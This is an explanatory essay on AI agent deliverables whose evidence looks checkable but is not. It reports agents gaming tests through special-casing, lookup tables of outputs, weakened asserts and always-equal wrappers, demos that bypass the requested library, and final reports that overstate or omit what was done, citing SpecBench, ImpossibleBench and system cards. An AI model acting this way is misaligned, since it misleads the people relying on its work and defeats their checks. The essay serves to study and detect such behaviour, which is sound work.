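# AI agent deliverables that look checkable but are not

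## What makes a piece of work checkable

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it and acts on the plan by opening files, running commands or searching the web. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, makes the decisions. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the actions and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys what people now delegate to agents and the documents, spreadsheets, presentations, code, plain answers and updated business records they get back. Agents such as Codex and Claude Code can work on one assignment for several days.

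A deliverable is what an agent hands over at the end of a task. A good one includes evidence that lets a reader check the rest, such as tests that exercise the code, formulas behind a total, links to sources, or a script that regenerates the figures. Sometimes an agent supplies evidence that looks right but doesn't support the work. The tests may pass whatever the code does, the total may be a number the agent typed in, or the linked source may cover a different question. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes the same gap in automated science, where systems produce plausible papers and programs faster than they can show that the results are correct. One of its examples is code that runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm.

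### The reader and the transcript

An agent leaves a transcript as well as a deliverable. The transcript records what the agent did, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and the output that came back. (It is also called a "trace" or "trajectory", according to Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.) Someone could read it to find out whether the agent really ran the tests, but few people do, partly because transcripts are so long. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that across 3,973 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in existing software, the average transcript had 35,664 lines and about three million characters, close to the length of *War and Peace*. For one pairing of agent and model, the average was above 144,000 lines.

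Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the few who opened the action logs skimmed them. The developers mostly reviewed the finished output. The sample is narrow, since the interviews date from July and August 2025 and 12 of the 17 people worked at one company. But most had years of programming experience, and someone who delegates a market summary has even less reason to open a log full of shell commands.

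An agent's final message is its own account of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the action logs, which the harness records rather than the agent, in 5,851 sessions between real developers and coding agents. The final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. But the share reported was the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a reader can't tell a bad session from a good one by how much the agent reports.

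Reading an agent's log does not always show whether its work is correct. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, ordering a pizza with extras, read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Other participants complained that the running commentary was long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that spoiled the result.

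Some teams therefore give the reading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or audits another model's work. For example, a tutorial from Anthropic sets up a judge that opens every page an agent cites, searches for the quoted words and decides whether they support the claim. But somebody still has to trust the judge's verdict, and *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long transcripts, cautions that language models in this role can overstate confidence and hide uncertainty.

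### Three conditions

A deliverable is checkable when the reader can carry out the check with reasonable effort, the result depends on the work having been done, and the check tests the claim actually made. For example, suppose an agent tells a traveller that it has booked a flight. As Anthropic points out, whether it has done so depends on what is in the reservation database. The traveller can look up the booking in a minute, the booking would be missing if the agent had done nothing, and finding it would confirm exactly what the agent claimed.

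*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent that searches the literature and produces research reports auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The paper proposes measuring that effort in minutes of expert time per claim. Taken literally, the standard is odd, because an agent can generate a report in minutes, and the faster it gets, the worse human checking looks by comparison. The paper's own example uses a steadier baseline, the effort of doing the research by hand. Evaluators of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, spent hours tracing code and logs to understand one misleading result, which was nearly as much work as doing the research themselves.

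Delegating a job should be compared with doing it by hand, and a cost model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the comparison fairly precise. The model counts running the agent, checking its work, and redoing the job whenever the check catches an error. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand, the agent gets it right 80% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors. Redoing the job then takes 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 hours on average, so if the agent's own cost is negligible, delegation saves time only when the check takes less than 8.2 hours. More thorough checks also take more work. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but the rest may need an independent recomputation or a specialist.

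Supporting evidence is meant to reduce the work of checking. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of marking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch soccer players would make this faster, though many answers would still take effort to check.

A check must also be able to fail when the agent has skipped or botched the work. A script that always reports success is much easier to write than one that runs a set of tests. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, an agent that had to write both the exercise and its grader often took that shortcut.

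Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on evidence for auditors of public companies, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and asking company staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion about a control. An agent's closing message is similar to an answer from company staff. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's fluent explanation verifies nothing, while database fields, test results and transaction receipts can supply evidence that is independent of the model's own account. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs an LLM reviewer to run the deliverable as its user would and to work out the expected answer from the specification, without using the agent's method.

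A check can meet both of these demands and still test the wrong thing. In the auditing standard, relevance means the relationship between the evidence and the particular assertion, and it depends on the test's design, its timing and how finely the test breaks the figures down. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) documents agents getting the design and the timing wrong. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a mock client standing in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Another agent sent out a fix for a live service and reported the service "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running.

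### An invented example

In an invented example, a company that sells software subscriptions asks an agent how many customers it lost last year and how that compares with its industry. The agent returns a two-page report with the headline "We lost 18.4% of our customers, against an industry average of 14%". The second figure links to an industry survey. The agent also provides a workbook with the breakdown and a script for recomputing the first figure. Everything looks in order, since the script runs and prints 18.4%, the workbook shows the same figure, and the link opens.

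The script, however, opens the customer file, prints a few progress messages and then prints the text "18.4%". It would print the same text if the file were empty. In the workbook, the percentage is a hard-coded value, a number typed in where a formula should compute it, so it doesn't change when a manager changes one customer from "left" to "stayed". Both checks are quick and test the right claim, but their results don't depend on whether anyone counted the customers.

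The headline figure has a different defect. The headline was about all customers, but 18.4% is the loss rate for monthly customers only. The company began the year with 4,000 customers on monthly plans and 8,000 on annual plans. It lost 736 monthly customers (18.4%) and 584 annual customers (7.3%), or 1,320 of all 12,000 (11.0%). Anyone who traces 18.4% back to the data will find it there and may well stop checking. The 18.4% figure is worse than the industry benchmark of 14%, while the overall rate of 11.0% is better.

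The 14% benchmark takes too long to check. The link leads to a 300-page survey behind a registration form, with no page number, so a busy manager won't find out whether the figure is there.

The script, the workbook and the headline agree because the agent copied one number into all three, so their agreement does not confirm the number, though it appears to. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor likewise cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

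### Errors, guesses and matters of judgement

A live formula in the workbook that added up the wrong column would have been an ordinary error, because the manager could have clicked on the cell, seen which column the formula used and found the mistake. If the agent had written that it was guessing at an industry average of about 14% and had no source, the manager might have been annoyed, but would have known how much weight to put on the number.

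Other work is hard to check however candidly the agent presents it. No database can settle whether a forecast for next year is sound or whether a letter treats a customer fairly, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts such goals among those that no single test can generally capture. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends dividing a job into pieces that match the available checks, which helps more with a financial model than with a fair letter. An agent misleads nobody by presenting such work as its own judgement, but it would mislead people if it attached a "fairness score: 94/100" that it had never computed.

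A deliverable can also be correct without being good evidence. If the agent had typed the correct 11.0% into the last line of the script, the answer would be true, but the script would support it no better. When Yang and colleagues annotate agents' reports, they count a claim as unsupported if it goes beyond what the records establish, but they do not treat it as false for that reason alone.

### Defect and intent

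The same defect can have different causes. The agent may have typed the percentage into the workbook because it failed to build a working formula and wanted to cover that up. It may have computed the figure properly elsewhere and pasted in the result without thinking about the reader. Or the tool that wrote the file may store only finished values. The workbook would look identical in all three cases. In the examples that Yang and colleagues collected, false or unsupported claims appeared alongside genuine edits and passing tests, and a report could mislead without any fabrication.

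Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. The standard case is an agent that tailors its code to the visible tests. Developers look for this with a held-out test, which the agent never sees, to check whether the code works beyond the visible tests. A failure on the held-out test shows that the code is deficient, but not whether the agent gamed the visible tests or overlooked a case. Telling those apart usually requires reading the transcript. The manager with the workbook can skip that step, because the percentage needs recomputing either way. A developer who wants agents to stop producing such workbooks still needs to know the cause, because a better file-writing tool won't help if the agent was covering something up.

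## Code that passes the tests without doing the job

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that when an agent writes more code than a developer can read, the developer has little but the tests to judge it by. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. If the agent can see the inputs and expected answers, it can write code that handles those inputs correctly and fails on almost all others. The test report will look the same as it would for good code.

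### How code can fit the tests and nothing else

Suppose a shop asks an agent for a function that prices parcels by the whole kilogram. (The example is invented.) The first kilogram costs 5 euros, each further kilogram costs 2 euros, and express delivery doubles the price. The shop supplies three tests: a 1 kg parcel costs 5, a 3 kg parcel costs 9, and a 1 kg express parcel costs 10. The agent runs the tests, looks at which ones fail, edits the code and tries again. It could stop at this function, which passes all three:

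```python
def parcel_price(kg, express=False):
    if kg == 3:
        return 9
    if express:
        return 10
    return 5
```

A 2 kg parcel breaks it. The price should be 7 euros, but the function returns 5, because the parcel neither weighs 3 kg nor travels express. This is special-casing, which means writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers. The agent need not have planned it. If it repairs one failing test at a time and never goes back to the pricing rule, it can get here one `if` at a time. The general solution is actually shorter:

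```python
def parcel_price(kg, express=False):
    price = 5 + 2 * (kg - 1)
    return 2 * price if express else price
```

An agent can take special-casing further by storing every test input and its expected output in a table, where the function looks up each answer. If the agent can get the expected outputs, this works for any number of tests, and the agent never has to work out the rule that produces them.

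A function can also fail without containing any stored answers. Suppose the agent writes the weight rule correctly for every weight, then adds a separate branch for express parcels that doubles the 5-euro starting price. Each rule the shop requested now has code, and the three tests pass. But the express branch ignores weight, so the function charges 10 euros for a 3 kg express parcel that should cost 18. No test combined the two rules, so the agent could pass without making them work together.

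Hiding the test file doesn't remove every source of answers. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes agents that open the test file and copy the answers from agents that special-case a worked example in the task description without opening any file. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models use special-casing, among other methods, to pass ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass.

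To find stored answers, *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, recommends listing the literal numbers and strings in the agent's code and looking for the same ones in the tests. A shared 0 or a standard error message is usually harmless, but an exact expected output needs explaining. The next step is to change the special-cased input slightly, as with the 2 kg parcel. Features that fail only in combination are harder to find this way, since the code may contain no suspicious constant.

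### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks for comparing AI systems, to measure how much passing the visible tests overstates a program's quality. The researchers' own solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

Each task comes with a written specification, some starter code and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may ask for all of that in one query. Across the 30 tasks there are 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 held-out ones, and the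 researchers' solutions pass both sets, so full marks are possible. The measure is a subtraction:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, about 2,000 times in all. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the held-out tests could be used to distinguish good work from bad. The gap between visible and held-out results was larger for weaker models, but even the strongest had some gap.

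The gap also grew with the size of the program. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that it widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper they give the figure as 27 and apply it to the 90th percentile, the gap that nine runs in ten stay below, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

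Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, because the number of possible interactions rises much faster than the number of features. The benchmark's design probably contributes too. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the longer programs are about nine times the size. The same number of tests will cover less of a bigger program, whether a person or an AI agent writes it.

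#### The lookup-table compiler

One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can execute. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored what each program printed in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it delivered computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks up the stored output and produces code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

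A search procedure called AIDE repeatedly asked Codex for new versions, scored each one on the visible tests and favoured the highest-scoring ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the lookup table over it because the lookup table had the higher visible score. This is worrying for anyone who has an agent make many attempts and keeps the one that passes the most tests, because that method will favour an attempt that games the tests even if most of the others are honest.

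The problem also occurs with search procedures other than AIDE. The researchers tried one that refines a single version step by step, and another that does the same but keeps the best version so far. Claude Code's gap stayed between roughly 43 and 48 points under all three procedures. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

#### Features that work alone

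Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, programs that missed edge cases, and programs whose features worked separately but not together, which they call feature isolation. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Feature isolation was the most common failure, especially among weaker models.

Their main example is an SQL database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of operation. One held-out query joined employees to departments, grouped the result by a column from the joined table and filtered the groups. It failed because the grouping code could not find the columns the join had added. The 35% is a rough figure because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine percentage points. The pattern is still clear enough,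 and it is the same as in the parcel function's express branch, on a larger scale.

To try to close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests and kept the held-out tests the same. The results were mixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler, where the agent struggled with a larger set of tests that had competing requirements. On several other tasks it barely moved. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap where the combinations are hard to get right.

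### A library that the demo never used

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, looked for a different kind of mismatch, in which the tests are sound but the code that passes them is not what the customer asked for. They work at Microsoft, and they asked GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, to rebuild one of the company's interface components, a data table with features such as sortable columns and selectable rows. The original uses React, a framework for building web pages, and the agent had to recreate it in Angular, a rival framework.

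The instructions asked for a library, a set of parts that other developers could use in their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos". A library has no web page of its own, so testing one requires a page that uses it. The 222 tests therefore operated a demo page in a browser. When the tests were available, the agent built that page itself.

The researchers used two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, and the instructions described them as a development aid, not the goal. In the third, it could still run them, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. When the agent could run the tests, it saw only their names and whether each passed, not their code. Each model did three runs per condition, for 18 in total.

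Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests when the researchers scored them afterwards. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, never used the tests and scored 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether each demo used the library for four parts of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. Of the 48 parts in those 12 runs, 12 had working library code that the demo never called, because the agent had duplicated the behaviour inside the demo. Another eight had no usable library code. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, though the agent's final message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" as implemented.

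The test scores don't show whether an agent's code relies on the library. One Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run both scored 222, and both passed all 29 column-resizing tests. To find out which code was resizing the columns, the researchers replaced the library's method for changing a column's width with one that does nothing, then reran those tests. The Claude run dropped from 29 passes to 17. The GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29, so its passes had never depended on the library.

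They repeated the replacement for all 12 parts with unused library code, and no result changed. When they disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries that the demos did use, passes fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other. A developer could do the same in a few minutes by disabling the function that matters and checking whether any test fails.

The tests affected the work in smaller ways too. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 tests that the agent wrote itself. None of the six Claude runs with access included either, even where the library was in use.

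The warning may have made some difference. All three Claude runs with the warning kept the library in use, while two of the three without it did not. But GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the warned runs in which it used the tests. This evidence is weak because there were only three runs per condition and the prompts differed in several places. The study also covers only one component and two models in a single agent, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

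### Measurements on newer models

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 show that the latest models still do better on visible tests than on held-out ones. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents. In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent received a written request and two example cases, and the researchers then tested the agent it built on six other cases. Eleven of the 50 runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. One of those eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases.

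In other tasks, the builder had to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs on these tasks. Two DeepSeek models, for instance, made their agents search each task for keywords and follow a script written for the matching category of visible tasks. The agents' scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases, but both fell by about 15 points on the held-out ones.

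*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of the strongest models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up software or designing an aircraft. Each model attempted each task eight times. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable. In the 21 tasks where the researchers could score visible and hidden cases the same way, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for every model except Gemini 4 Argon, where it was 35. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model overall, had a gap of 14.5.

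In the software tasks, models that can work on a task for hours made 896 attempts, and 134 of these (about one in seven) passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. These tasks are harder than usual because the researchers discarded any that a leading agent already did well, so the rate in everyday programming could be quite different.

Several failures looked like special-casing. One task was to speed up MicroPython, a compact Python interpreter. Gemini 4 Argon added hard-coded fast paths for functions in the public tests, and these failed the hidden checks. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs and left the core of the interpreter as slow as before. In a task to make 3D models of machine parts from drawings, Argon's best attempt reproduced two example parts exactly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on held-out parts of the same kinds.

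Cole and colleagues also had language models read every attempt for signs of cheating, and checked each finding by hand. They counted exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. The count includes Argon's fast paths, but the researchers describe Sol's shortcuts as a failure to test widely enough. The difference between the two seems small. As in SpecBench, outright exploits are far too rare to explain the gap.

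Asking the agents to be more careful did not help much. In two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some of the agents to check every change against the visible cases and keep it only if it was better than the old version. These agents rejected more of their changes but scored no better on the hidden cases. Cole and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some agents might fit the visible tests so closely because their training rewarded passing such tests.

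### Limited ability or gaming

Failing held-out tests does not prove gaming, as *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on coding tasks, also cautions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was much larger in runs that a language model judged to be reward hacking, but that judge had seen the held-out scores, so its verdicts were not independent of the gap.

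Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between scores on SpecBench's two sets of tests as gaming, arguing that a program that meets the specification would pass both. But weaker models had larger gaps, as you would expect if limited ability caused them.

SpecBench's appendix contains the best counterexample to the idea that a gap between visible and held-out scores means an agent gamed the visible tests. In an earlier, separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, working against more than 900 valid C programs that developers use to check production compilers. It never worked against SpecBench's visible tests, so it could not have gamed them. Yet the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

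Nearly all the failures came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 check for such errors, so a compiler that was perfect on valid programs but never rejected an invalid one would lose about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues still count this as reward hacking, because the project had optimised for tests that covered only valid programs. It seems more natural to call it an omission in the tests that nobody noticed. The measure can also err in the other direction, since a compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and the gap between its scores is zero.

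In some cases, SpecBench can show that an agent gamed the tests, but the evidence is in the code rather than in the gap between visible and held-out test scores. No honest attempt at a compiler produces a table of recorded outputs. Even then, limited ability plays some part, because the real compiler from the same run had passed only about half of the visible tests.

*Building to the Test* has better evidence on ability. The same agents built real libraries in all six runs without tests, so not knowing how to write one can't explain the missing libraries. In four of its six runs with tests, Claude had a library in use and scored 222. GPT-5.5's highest score with a working library was 173, so it may have been unable to get the whole table working that way in the time it chose to spend.

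Ma and colleagues discuss whether the agent left out functionality deliberately or failed to notice it was missing. In one run, GPT-5.5 set out to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. The final messages that describe a complete library suggest instead that the agent did not notice what was missing. The do-nothing replacement can't show which explanation is right.

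OWE-Bench compares the agents with a reference to distinguish overfitting from the effect of harder hidden cases. In the task of designing concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden scores for the best-known designs on the same buildings. The agents' gap was larger by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly half of that excess came from building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The small remainder might reflect fitting to the visible cases, and the comparison covers six models on one task. The agents' own forecasts suggest poor judgement. All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. An agent that knew its code worked only on the visible cases would have had reason to predict a lower score, unless it was misreporting that too.

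Agents also fail tests that they have no chance to game. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write complete programs from a requirements document and kept the acceptance tests hidden until the agents had submitted their work. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, 95 of the 121 fully graded failures passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. Because those agents could not have special-cased the tests, a program that misses a few held-out tests may just be unfinished. A fall from 97% to 0% is a good reason to check the code for the table.

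## Tests that were weakened or could never fail

An agent can also get a passing result by changing the test. The test may be too loose to catch errors in the code, and even if the code is correct, the test may provide no evidence of that.

### How a test gives way

In the parcel shop, a 3 kg express parcel should cost 18 euros, and a faulty function charged 10. This test catches the fault, because an `assert` line makes a test fail when the statement after it is false:

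```python
def test_express_doubles_price():
    assert parcel_price(3, express=True) == 18
```

Suppose the agent edits the test instead of repairing the function:

```python
def test_express_doubles_price():
    assert parcel_price(3, express=True) > 0
```

Now any positive price will do, including 10 euros. Someone who runs the original test on a correct function, or the weakened test on the faulty one, gets the same line from pytest, a common testing tool for Python:

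```
test_parcels.py::test_express_doubles_price PASSED
```

The agent could also change the expected value from 18 to 10. That is worse than loosening the test, because the test will then fail when somebody fixes the function. Or it could delete the test or mark it for pytest to skip. A developer who remembers the old numbers can notice either of these, because deleting a test lowers the total and pytest counts skipped tests separately. Changing the expected value or loosening the check leaves the count the same, so the edited line is the only sign of the change.

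Tests that replace a component are harder to judge. Programmers often replace a slow or expensive part of a system with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. A test of a checkout page can reasonably use a mock bank. But if the agent mocks the pricing function so that it always returns 18, and then checks that the page shows 18, the test passes whatever the real function does. The plugin that started against a mock client and then hung for the user failed in much the same way.

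Tests that the agent writes from scratch can be unable to catch a wrong result. A test that calls `parcel_price(3, express=True)` and checks nothing will pass unless the function crashes. A test can also repeat the code's own calculation. If the function and the test both calculate the express price as 2 × 5, the test will pass even if that calculation is wrong. The same problem occurs if the agent runs its function, sees 10 and pastes 10 into the test as the expected price. This is not necessarily deliberate, since the agent may have taken the expected price from the code when it should have used the shop's pricing rule.

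Many edits to tests are legitimate. If a shop raises its prices, for example, someone has to update the expected prices in its tests. An edit is suspect when the code's output has changed but the requirement has not.

### ImpossibleBench

On an ordinary task, someone has to read an agent's work to find out whether it passed the tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that need by making an honest pass impossible. It adapts two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in real Python projects, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task.

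In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected answer. For example, one puzzle is to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the altered test expects 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the model kept the original check and added another that requires a different answer for the same input, so no function that behaves consistently can pass both. Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The ideal score is therefore zero, and any pass counts as cheating.

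A language model can make mistakes when altering tests, so the researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests against both the known correct fix and the unrepaired code. They discarded any that passed with either, which left 349 tasks in each version. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles this way because they had no reference solutions for them.

The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5's rate on the one-off puzzles was 2.9%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

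Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. The researchers suggest this is because an agent has to understand a lot of code in a hard task before it can find a shortcut.

#### Four ways to pass

The researchers had Claude Opus 4 sort the cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of cases: editing tests, special-casing, tampering with comparisons, and keeping hidden records of earlier calls.

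In one of GPT-5's tasks, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that counts as equal to any string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that recognised the test's inputs, counted the calls and gave a different answer on the second call. Neither trick involves editing the test file, so a developer who only looks for edited tests would miss both. GPT-5's wrapper would also have stayed in the product, where every later equality check against a string would be true.

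*ImpossibleBench* describes another run by Sonnet 3.7, more fully in the version submitted for conference review. The agent fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and confirmed the fix with its own script. It then ran into the altered test, correctly concluded that the test was wrong, and reversed the check. It admitted in its final summary that it "had to update the test case". The agent had disobeyed two instructions, but its code and the reversed check were both correct, and the user could read about the change.

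The benchmark counts this run and GPT-5's wrapper the same way, so its rates measure how often agents break the rules to get a pass, not how often they deliver wrong code. Since the Claude models mostly edited tests, some of the code they delivered may have been correct.

#### Instructions, access and a way out

How often the models cheated on the puzzles depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When told to implement the function and not modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. When also told to stop at a flawed test and not shape the code to pass it, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 54% with the stricter instructions and 66% with looser ones, and Opus 4.1's was 50% and 55%.

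Hiding the test files brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the files read-only was a compromise that let agents do about as well on the solvable tasks. The researchers also restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them could not improve a score. Read-only access helped most with models that mainly cheat by editing tests, such as Opus 4.1. It does not prevent agents from special-casing tests or using objects that compare equal to everything.

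In the main experiments, the agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns even when the task was impossible. The researchers then let an agent end the run by submitting a phrase that asks for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have come from having no acceptable way to give up.

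Zhong and colleagues also tested LLM judges on the transcripts. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case that a judge missed, Opus 4.1 had to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings in place of the outdated ones. The test had been altered so that it passed only if the old name took precedence when both were present. Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct version, then reversed it after the test failed and explained the change as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, and a busy human reviewer might have too.

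### Impossible tasks in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic runs its own set of impossible coding tasks with tools similar to those in Claude Code, both with and without an instruction that discourages hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports that the model hacked less often than all its predecessors, both with and without the instruction. The card shows the rates in a chart. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises the card, gives them as 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

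Anthropic calls the improvement slight in its caption, which seems fair. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts per condition. In that case, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% would be three attempts, and the drop from 37.5% to 20.0% with the instruction would be seven.

An instruction against hacking doesn't always help. In the same summary, on impossible tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, Mythos Preview's hacking rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

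The trend is hard to follow in later cards. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on impossible tasks and covers reward hacking in its review of training data. That section is back in the November card for the next models, judging by the outline in Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has replaced the model behind the April percentages several times since, so they can't be taken as the current rate.

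These figures also can't be compared with the ImpossibleBench rates, because the tasks, tools and instructions differ. Zhong and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not disclose how it built or scored the impossible tasks in an earlier system card, for Opus 4.1.

### How far the rates carry over to ordinary work

An agent that cheats on 37.5% of impossible tasks would probably cheat on a smaller share of real work, because most real tasks have an honest solution and an agent has no reason to touch the tests once it finds one. If, for illustration, one real task in 50 had a test that contradicted the request, and the agent gamed half of those, it would cheat in this way on 1% of its tasks. The true figure depends on how often real tests are wrong or too hard for the agent to pass honestly, which neither ImpossibleBench nor Anthropic's test measures.

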